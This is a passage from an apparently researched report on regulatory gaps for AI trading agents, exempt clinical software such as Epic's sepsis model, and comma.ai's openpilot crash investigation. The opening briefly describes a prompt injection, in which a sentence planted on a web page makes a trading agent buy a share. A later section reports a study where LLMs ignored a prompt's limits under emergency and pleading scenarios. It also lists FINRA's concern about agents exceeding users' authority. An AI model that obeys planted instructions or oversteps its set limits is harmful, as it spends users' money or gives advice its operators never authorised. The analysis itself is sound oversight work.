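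Other questions concerned the agents' behaviour. Agents with similar training might all sell at once and deepen a fall in the market. An agent might also act on a false rumour or a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material it reads. For example, someone could plant a sentence on a web page instructing the agent to buy a particular share, and the resulting order could pass every check at the gateway.

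The members asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August, and none appears to have followed. The post notes that the SEC did not have to answer, because the letter was a request from members of the minority party, and that agencies sometimes reply to such letters privately.

The letter also encouraged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. The agency had withdrawn that proposal in June 2025. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) warned that the agency can suffocate innovation if it treats novelty as suspect.

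According to elmerdata.ai, Atkins also said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. That principle fits Robinhood's in-app agents fairly well, but it is harder to apply when a developer supplies the agent, the customer connects it and the broker provides only the account, because each can say another party deployed it.

The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that in October the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for AI guidance. That instruction is useful to a registered adviser with an AI tool, but it does not settle whether an AI developer is an adviser.

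### FINRA's position

FINRA has described the risks without writing new rules for them. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert lists the risks that an agent may exceed the user's intended authority, act without human approval, lack knowledge of the field or take so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. He also describes a type of agent that analyses the market, develops a strategy and executes the trades.

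Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, says in a FINRA article that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses and that the article creates no new requirements. But he is writing about brokers' own use of agents. If a broker's employee sets an agent to trade for clients, the firm clearly has to supervise it. The article is much less helpful when the agent belongs to the client.

### The Mills Review in the United Kingdom

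Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has considered the boundary more directly. It regulates particular activities, such as advising on investments, and calls the boundary around them its perimeter. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The resulting report, FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), came out on 6 July and contains seven recommendations.

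Mills found the activity-based regulatory perimeter broadly sound, according to Kirk, Toms and colleagues in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. The main difficulty he identified was general-purpose AI that influences consumers' decisions from outside the perimeter. He recommended that the FCA review these models within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* adds that this work should cover how people use the models for savings, investments and pensions. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter or leave things as they are.

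The Mills Review also sets out five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, AI prepares an action and a person approves the key steps. At the fifth, AI carries out approved actions while a person monitors it. A Robinhood customer who turned off trade approvals would move roughly from the fourth level to the fifth. Kirk and colleagues report Mills's concern that consent given once may not be enough for an agent that makes many small decisions, because the consumer could be harmed before noticing.

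### What the FCA has done since

EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work by October. In the speech the article covers, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, the FCA's chief data officer, Rusu (2026), asked providers of general-purpose AI for clear and consistent disclaimers when their systems produce financial information or advice. She also promised to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, but the FCA set no deadline for it.

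The FCA says that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside. Many consumers don't know this. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, 44 per cent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a larger survey, only 40 per cent recognised that they would have no formal route for redress over investment advice from a general-purpose tool.

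A disclaimer could correct that belief, but it would not reduce the number of bad suggestions, and people who use an agent every day may soon stop reading it.

On the day of the speech, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to EconoTimes, the examples introduce no new requirements, and firms remain responsible for AI services they buy from others. The FCA then published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November, setting out its expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agentic products. This goes beyond supervising the broker alone, although the expectations do not by themselves bring technology providers inside the regulatory perimeter.

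### Customer choice and the untested combination

There is a reasonable case for letting customers choose their own tools. An investor may follow a newsletter, a home-made spreadsheet or a relative's advice, and the broker does not have to test any of them. Brokers have also accepted orders from customers' own programs for years. If brokers had to approve every agent, they would probably allow a few large companies' products and exclude software that customers wrote at home.

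An official connection can also be safer than what people would do without one. In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) contrasts its service with "workarounds or unofficial APIs", meaning unapproved ways for software to reach an account. Giving an agent a separate account with a limited balance is safer than giving it a brokerage password, which may expose every account to trading and withdrawals.

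The objection is that every party can disclaim responsibility for how the agent and the broker's system work together. The broker tests its gateway but not the agent's judgement. The AI developer tests a general-purpose model but may never have tested it with this broker's tools. The customer has accepted responsibility but usually can't test the gateway or the model, and the developer may soon change the model. When an order is valid but unsuitable, it is hard to name anyone in the United States with a clear duty to test beforehand, control changes or correct the fault, unless the developer or broker counts as the adviser. This arrangement is therefore a strong candidate for an oversight gap.

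The argument from choice is strongest for an agent that the customer has selected or built, particularly if the account holds a small sum and approvals are on. It is weaker for an agent on the broker's own menu. Robinhood knows which models it offers and which tools they can call, so it could test each model on the same instructions with simulated money and record how often it buys the wrong share, spends the wrong amount or ignores a request for caution. It could repeat the test before offering a new version and publish the results. Customers could still choose a poor strategy, but they would know how reliably the agent follows their instructions.

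## Testing clinical software that was exempt from device review

A hospital can test clinical software that no regulator has reviewed, just as a broker can test the agents it offers before customers use them. The maker of an FDA-cleared device has at least had to submit some evidence to the agency, but for exempt software the hospital may have only the maker's own figures.

The hospital therefore has to measure how accurate the software is on its own patients and how it changes clinicians' decisions, and repeat both measurements after each update. If the software contains a language model, the hospital should also check whether it performs only the function that made it exempt.

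### Instructions as a boundary

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether a written instruction can keep a language model within the exemption. They used 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. In the prompt, they told each model that it was a decision support tool in an outpatient clinic and that the FDA had not authorised it because it was not a device. They also instructed it not to give a specific diagnosis or directive, especially in a time-critical emergency.

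In each conversation, the researchers first asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and finally pleaded for help as "just an intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, so each percentage below comes from 25 answers. They then repeated the test with a longer prompt that added 48 examples of device and non-device advice from FDA's 2022 guidance.

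| Share of answers with device-like advice | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Under the short prompt, Llama-3 started to give device-like preventive advice in four conversations, then replaced it with an apology. The 48 examples did not change the overall emergency rates. The researchers designed the intern's plea to make the models break the rules, but the models had usually broken them already.

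Some of the advice would suit a bystander, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, and some only a clinician, such as giving intravenous antibiotics for sepsis. Weissman and his co-authors judged all of it clinically appropriate, but their table of examples lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

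The study shows that an instruction is weak evidence of what a model will do. A maker could still cite its prompt as evidence of what it intended the software to do, which largely determines whether US law treats the software as a device. But a hospital that accepts the prompt as proof of how the software behaves has not tested the software.

However, the study measured whether the model's output fell into a legal category, not whether it caused harm. A model that obeyed the prompt perfectly would have refused to recommend adrenaline to someone treating anaphylaxis, so in some scenarios the patient was better off when the model broke the rule. Instead of relying on the prompt, a maker could use ordinary code to recognise emergencies and show a fixed message. The hospital would then need to know how often that code misses an emergency.

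Newer models may behave differently. FDA has also relaxed its position on single recommendations since the study, although software that gives advice for an emergency still counts as a device. The study's method remains more useful than its percentages, because a hospital can run the same 25 conversations on the exact version it plans to use, with its own instructions.

Disclaimers are an even weaker boundary. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) screened models' answers to 500 medical questions and their readings of 1,500 medical images for medical disclaimers. The share of answers that included one fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025. For image readings, the share fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025.

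### The Epic sepsis model

Software that stays within its intended function can still perform badly. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic patient records to US hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis from those records. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model, which did not have FDA clearance.

The Epic sepsis model shows what can happen when many hospitals adopt a predictor before anyone outside the company that made it has tested it widely. It isn't a clear example of exempt software, though, because a sepsis warning supports an urgent decision, and Freyer and colleagues point out that AI for intensive care often fails the US exemption criteria for that reason. They also list a competing product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, among FDA-authorised devices.

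Researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test in June 2021. They applied the Epic Sepsis Model to 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

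NEJM Journal Watch gives the counts behind that result. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 cases, and the model missed 67 per cent of them. It issued alerts for nearly 7,000 patients, of whom 12 per cent had sepsis. The number of alerts per true case follows from these figures:

- Cases with an alert: 2,552 × 0.33 ≈ 842
- Patients with an alert: 842 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 7,000
- Alerted patients per true case: 7,000 ÷ 842 ≈ 8.3

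For each patient the model correctly flagged as having sepsis, staff would have had to assess about seven others who did not have it. The model would have given no alert for about 1,700 sepsis cases, although doctors may have recognised many of them unaided.

The calculation counts only the first alert for each patient. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

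Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor ordered them at noon and the score rose at 12.15, the model could appear to have predicted sepsis without giving the doctor any new information. The Michigan researchers excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

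Epic replied in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can. The company said a higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts for ordinary doctors and nurses. It would, but it would also have missed more than the 67 per cent of cases missed at the lower threshold. The AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

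Even a model that performs equally well everywhere can produce very different numbers of false alerts. At Michigan it detected 33 per cent of cases and correctly gave no alert for 83 per cent of patients without sepsis, who made up about 93 per cent of the total. In a hospital where only 3 per cent of patients develop sepsis, the same rates would mean that about 6 per cent of alerts were correct:

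(0.33 × 0.03) ÷ (0.33 × 0.03 + 0.17 × 0.97) ≈ 0.057

Staff there would have to assess nearly 18 patients for each true case. A hospital that relied on Michigan's figure of eight would plan for less than half that workload.

Later studies of the first version mostly agreed with Michigan. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of the studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a wider range, from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

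Patel and colleagues also reviewed Epic's other models and found that the company's figures were too high for only some of them. Epic's index for predicting whether a patient will deteriorate averaged 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own. Its model for end-of-life care scored 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic reported. A hospital can't tell from a supplier's brochure whether the reported figure is too high.

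### What the second version changed

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and can be tuned on each hospital's past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model detected 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of correct alerts.

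| Health system | Threshold score | AUROC | Correct alerts | Alerted patients per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 4 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 5 |

The new version beat the old one at every site. In Michigan the number of alerts per true case was about the same as in the 2021 study, but the model now found 60 per cent of cases instead of 33. That comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The new model's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, depending on the site. The results were also consistent with Epic's own figure for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86.

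Still, the thresholds show why a hospital can't copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 found. The update creates a similar problem within one hospital. Both versions produce scores from 0 to 100, but the 2021 study used a threshold of 6, and a hospital that kept that threshold after updating could have received far too many alerts.

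The reported accuracy also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. The model detected 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there. The exclusion may matter less than it seems, since many of the excluded patients were probably visibly ill on arrival.

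The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Its accuracy figures could also be somewhat too high, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt both orders, which makes it more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. A hospital that monitors a live tool has the same problem, but can avoid it by first recording the tool's scores without showing them to staff.

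By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### How many hospitals test their tools

In 2024, 71 per cent of US hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent national figures on testing, based on what those hospitals said about evaluating it.

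| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Only some or a few models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models had risen from 63 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias a year earlier. Very few hospitals said they did no testing. Most of the rest answered "don't know", including 21 per cent when asked about bias, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

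These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only about half of the invited hospitals replied, and a hospital could answer "yes" after a full validation study or a brief look at the supplier's results. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each may assume another has run the test.

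The survey also predates the rapid spread of generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Its most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations, and a third of hospitals used it to summarise patients' records for handovers between nurses. The paper does not report how many hospitals had tested these tools, and the 2024 rates cover only predictive models.

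Chang and colleagues found that large hospitals and those in a wider health system were more likely to test. Money and staff are part of the reason, but small hospitals also see too few cases to measure a tool's accuracy precisely. Suppose a tool detects 60 per cent of sepsis cases. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year, of which 2.2 per cent involve sepsis, would see 44 cases a year, and its estimate of the detection rate could easily be wrong by 14 percentage points in either direction. It could not distinguish a fall to 50 per cent from chance variation. To reduce the margin to 5 points, it would need about 370 cases, or more than eight years of admissions. Small hospitals would have to pool their results to notice such a decline in time.

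### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Testing the software alone does not show what happens to patients, because a clinician may reject bad advice or ignore good advice. The US exemption for decision support relies on clinicians rejecting bad advice.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

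| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, if a tool gave wrong advice on 50 of 1,000 mammograms, inexperienced radiologists would still rate about 10 of the 50 correctly and very experienced ones about 23. The table compares wrong advice only with right advice, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made without any advice. The suggestions were also simulated, and their error rate of 30 per cent is high for a product in use. It is hard to say which way that biases the result, because frequent errors might make radiologists suspicious, while a tool that is nearly always right might lead them to stop checking.

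Experience also mattered in a later experiment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast imaging study, gave trainee radiologists written cases with AI estimates of cancer risk. Automation bias was much less common in the more advanced group (odds ratio 0.09), but the study had only 20 trainees, so the true difference could be much smaller.

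*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy from its starting level. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 per cent or less. A hospital that banned such a tool to avoid automation bias would also lose the benefit of its correct advice.

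Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A hospital that had measured only the model's accuracy would have greatly overestimated how much it helped physicians.

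### Whether the clinician's review is a safeguard

On this evidence, clinicians who review the software's advice catch some errors, but too few for a hospital to rely on their review alone. Review probably works best when an experienced clinician can check the advice against something on the screen, such as a dosing rule beside the patient's weight. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A sepsis score is close to the worst case because a nurse can confirm every input and still not know whether a score of 35 is too high.

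The same review finds that showing reasons for a recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. This is a problem for the exemption, which treats being able to review those reasons as a safeguard. A clear explanation could meet the fourth criterion and still make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

The experiments do not show that exempt products are unlawful, because the statutory exemption depends on whether clinicians *can* review the basis for a recommendation, not whether they do. They also do not show that clinicians in practice are as easily influenced as study volunteers. A doctor who knows the patient, can order another test and is accountable for the result has more reason to check, but may have little time to do so with 20 other patients waiting.

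A hospital can measure how a tool's advice affects its own clinicians. It could take 60 old cases with known outcomes and divide them at random into three groups. Clinicians would see no advice with the first group, correct advice with the second and deliberately wrong advice with the third. The division should be different for each clinician, so that the results don't depend on one group having harder cases. If accuracy is 75 per cent without advice, 90 with correct advice and 40 with wrong advice, the tool raises accuracy by 15 points when it is right and lowers it by 35 when it is wrong. It would then have to be right more than 70 per cent of the time to do more good than harm, if every mistake mattered equally. A missed cancer matters more than an unnecessary scan, so a hospital should normally require a much higher figure.

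### Why few incident reports prove little

A supplier that cites the absence of reported injuries is offering weak evidence that its software is safe, because US reporting duties for medical devices don't cover software that is not a device. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA, which publishes reports in a database called MAUDE. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Clinicians can report a problem with non-device software voluntarily, but few would think to use a device reporting system for it.

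The maker is usually the first to judge whether its software is a device. If it wrongly decides the software is exempt, the reports that might have revealed the mistake are also missing.

Staff may not recognise the software's part in an injury either. A broken pump stops or sounds an alarm, but a sepsis model that misses a case gives no visible sign. The patient deteriorates, and the record shows a late diagnosis, which also happens without software. A nurse at one bedside could not have seen how often the model missed cases. The Michigan researchers found about 1,700 missed cases by comparing scores with outcomes across more than 38,000 hospitalisations.

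Suppose software contributes to 100 injuries in a year. If staff suspect the software in one case out of ten, and report one in ten of those, they file one report. If the software is not a device and nobody has to report, there may be none. The database also doesn't record how often people used a product, so even an accurate count of injuries would not give an injury rate.

Device databases are a poor basis for comparing certified and exempt software, because makers of certified software have to look for problems and report them. A certified sepsis tool with 30 reports might be safer than an exempt one with none.

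A hospital learns more by checking software for harm than by waiting for reports. The think tank Paragon Health Institute proposes that AI devices with unpredictable outputs and a real potential for harm undergo either periodic retesting or continuous performance monitoring, while lower-risk devices rely on ordinary safety processes. A hospital can sort its exempt software the same way. For a tool that summarises patient records, clinicians could compare 200 summaries with the full records every three months and whenever the supplier changes the model, and count the omissions that would have changed a patient's treatment.

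## Investigating crashes that involve added driver-assistance software

US law requires some makers of driver-assistance software to report serious crashes, while makers of exempt medical software don't have to report injuries. Crash reports helped NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, open its investigation of comma.ai, whose openpilot software can steer and brake cars built by other companies. A report shows only that the software may have been involved. An investigator still has to work out what was controlling the car and whether a factory system would have failed the same way.

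### The investigation of comma.ai

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, on 21 September 2026. It covers about 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices, along with openpilot. At this stage the agency asks whether there may be a safety defect. If it finds enough evidence, it moves on to an engineering analysis and can later seek a recall.

According to Lambert, the agency knows of five crashes in which cars with comma devices hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured up to 11 others, some seriously. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* reports 14 injuries because it includes the deaths.

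NHTSA learned of the crashes from companies' reports, a consumer complaint and its own enquiries to police. According to Lambert, the agency has established that comma's system was active, or at least switched on, in "multiple crashes", which may mean fewer than five. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), from the Chinese motor-industry outlet 汽车商业评论, points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car. NHTSA is investigating because its early view, which is not yet a finding, is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

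The agency also quotes comma's advertising, including the promise that openpilot "[c]an drive for hours without intervention". This could help NHTSA show that misuse was foreseeable regardless of comma's instructions, because a company that promises hours without intervention can expect some drivers to stop watching the road.

*第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that neither comma nor its founder, George Hotz, had answered TechCrunch's questions by late September. Hotz had stepped back from running the company day to day in 2022. By early December, there appears to have been no finding, no recall and no public reply from comma. None of the ten other investigations NHTSA opened between 23 October and 19 November was an engineering analysis of comma's products.

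The silence is not evidence in comma's favour, because the case was less than three months old. Land Line reports that NHTSA spent about a year and a half on its preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system before upgrading the investigation.

### The Louisiana crash

One of the two fatal crashes happened in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, where a 2022 Toyota RAV4 with a comma device hit a stopped emergency vehicle. IT之家 relays a state police account of what appears to be the same crash. The RAV4 hit a marked, empty Gonzales police car that was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two passengers in the RAV4's back seat died.

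The RAV4 was reportedly running FrogPilot, a fork (modified version) of openpilot. Lambert reports that Comma told NHTSA the device "appears to have been running" third-party software. This is the closest the company has come to a public defence, and its strength depends on whether FrogPilot's developers changed the part that failed.

NHTSA thinks forks may have been involved in some of the other crashes too. The second fatal crash is harder to assess because its report number does not match any crash in the public data.

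The police car had its lights on, so the driver may not have been looking, but an investigator should first check the traffic ahead. If the RAV4 was following a van that changed lanes at the last moment, the police car could have come into view only two seconds before impact. In that case, an attentive driver or a car with a better camera might also have hit it.

### What an investigator has to establish

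Four questions come before any judgement about a defect.

| Question | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which software was running? | The exact version and settings stored on the device | The brand of the device, since comma's hardware also runs forks |
| Was it engaged? | The device's log, matched to the time of impact | A device that was on but only recording |
| What was controlling the brakes? | Commands on the car's internal network | Openpilot may have been steering while the factory cruise control set the speed |
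| What was the driver doing? | The driver-facing camera, pedal and steering records, and phone records | A driver who brakes just before impact switches openpilot off, so the last entry may read "disengaged" |

Comma's *Supported Cars* list shows which system controls speed in each model. This is a useful starting point for the third question, but a fork or a different setting can change which system controls speed, so the investigator needs the record from the car itself.

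The strength of the braking also helps to show what applied the brakes, because openpilot brakes only up to a set limit. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and starts to brake 60 metres from a stopped vehicle. If that limit is 3.5 metres per second squared, the car would hit the vehicle at

√(30² − 2 × 3.5 × 60) ≈ 21.9 metres per second, or about 49 mph.

If a driver braked at 8 metres per second squared from the same point, the car would stop with about four metres to spare. Recorded braking at that rate would suggest that the driver or the car's own emergency system braked, unless a fork of the software had raised its braking limit. If no braking was recorded, neither the software nor the driver responded in time.

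If the device saved its video, the investigator can also replay the approach through several versions of the software. If a fork misses the police car but comma's release detects it, the fault is probably in the fork. If both miss it, the fork's changes are unlikely to be the main cause. But a replay can't show what the driver would have done with an earlier warning. The test also has to include the version the car was running when it crashed. Comma released openpilot 0.11.2 on 23 October 2026, eight months after the Louisiana crash, so testing only that release would reveal little about the software in the RAV4.

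Much of this evidence may be missing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, found that inconsistent recording by Level 2 systems hinders crash investigations. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* recommends that new cars capable of Level 2 driving record when the system was available and engaged, which alerts it gave and which faults it had. Even a car that met this recommendation might record only that its factory system was off, and nothing about the comma device. The best evidence about added software is on the added device, which a crash can destroy and an owner can remove.

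### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order applies only to companies that the agency names and serves with the order. There were 106 of them in May 2026. The list of companies attached to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) includes Comma.ai, Inc. but has no entry under the name FrogPilot. Drivers and independent dealers have no duty to report.

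A named company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if it meets three conditions:

- It happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States.
- The system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end.
- Someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

The company has five calendar days to report a crash after learning of it. A news story or a customer's complaint counts as learning of it, even if the company has not checked the facts. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day.

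The order covers forks indirectly. For an equipment maker, it applies to any car whose Level 2 system includes that maker's equipment. A car running FrogPilot on a comma device appears to meet that description, so comma would have to report a crash even if it wrote none of the modified code. If an owner ran the same fork on home-made hardware, comma might still have to report because of the software it contributed, but the fork's developer would have no duty under the order.

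The car's maker may also have a duty to report. For car makers, the order covers vehicles they built that are "equipped with" a Level 2 system, and the definition does not require the system to be factory-installed. Honda is on the list, so it might have to report a crash in a Honda running openpilot if it learned of one. Only one company needs to file unless the other has materially different information.

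In the 30-second window, a car at 67 mph covers 900 metres. The window has to be that long because drivers often take over just before impact, and a rule that counted only systems engaged at impact would miss those crashes. The order also counts failed attempts to engage the system. Because the rule is so broad, some reports concern crashes the software did not cause. If a driver switched openpilot off 25 seconds before hitting a stopped lorry, the crash could be reportable even though the driver had been steering and braking for most of the approach.

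NHTSA reduced the reporting burden in changes that took effect on 16 June 2025. It dropped most duplicate reports, monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes. Companies now have to update a report only when they receive new information. For Level 2 systems, a crash is not reportable just because a car was towed, so the data can miss a stopped-vehicle crash in which nobody was badly hurt.

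In 2026, NHTSA kept the order "in its current form" and asked for a three-year renewal of its approval to collect the reports (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers and for confusion about who is driving. It declined to require total mileage because it uses the order for early warning, not for comparing companies. NHTSA plans to turn the order, which otherwise runs until April 2028, into a regulation.

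### Crashes that makers never hear about

A company can't report a crash it doesn't know about. The NTSB found this problem at Ford after two fatal crashes involving the company's BlueCruise system, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Ford learned of the first from a social media post two weeks later and of the second when NTSB investigators called after a month, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that collection to detect reportable crashes. The NTSB concluded that nobody can be sure the federal data are complete if carmakers have no way to learn of such crashes.

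Reports can also come long after a crash. In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla*. The order's deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, so a report filed months after the crash is not always a violation.

Comma can easily miss a death in a car fitted with its device, since even Ford can miss one in a car it built. An owner may remove the device after a crash, and the police may not recognise it. Comma also bans unsafe forks from its servers, which could make this worse by cutting the company off from data about the cars most likely to crash.

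The NTSB recommends that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their maker automatically after a reportable crash. This would not help with older cars whose owners have added a device. Consumer Reports proposes more broadly that any maker with the technical ability to monitor its vehicles should have to identify and report crashes. Comma publishes a running count of miles and sells its device partly as a cloud dashcam, so it receives at least some data from its users. Under this proposal, it would have to look for crashes in those data. But that would mean monitoring drivers more closely, and some openpilot users may have chosen the product because they can control it themselves.

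### What the mileage can show

Comma says that people have driven 414.6 million miles with its devices. With three known deaths, the rate is

3 ÷ 414.6 million × 100 million ≈ 0.72 deaths per 100 million miles.

The average for all US driving was about 1.2 in 2024 and somewhat lower in 2025. By these figures, a car with a comma device looks safer than average, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

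| Assumption | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Three deaths over all of comma's miles | 0.72 |
| The same, without the Louisiana deaths because of the fork | 0.24 |
| One more crash with two deaths that nobody reported | 1.21 |
| Three deaths, counting only miles with openpilot engaged | 1.29 |
| All three deaths within the latest 100 million miles | 3.00 |

The fourth row uses comma's figure of 56 per cent for the share of miles driven with openpilot engaged. The company published it when its total was just over 100 million miles, and the share may have changed since. The last row illustrates a mismatch in time, because the company's total has built up over years, while the Louisiana crash happened in 2026 and the investigation covers only the last three generations of hardware. The date of the other fatal crash could change the result a great deal.

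Even with complete data, the national average would be the wrong comparison for openpilot. It includes old cars, drunk drivers and rural roads, while people tend to use lane centring and cruise control on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile. The cars openpilot supports are also likely to be fairly new. Openpilot could therefore be more dangerous than ordinary driving on the same motorway and still appear safer than the national average.

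A supervised system's crash record also depends on how often the driver intervenes. If openpilot misses a stopped car 50 times and the driver brakes in time on 49 of them, the public data contain at most one crash, because NHTSA does not collect near misses under the order. The record may look good because the drivers are careful enthusiasts, and it could worsen as less careful people buy the product.

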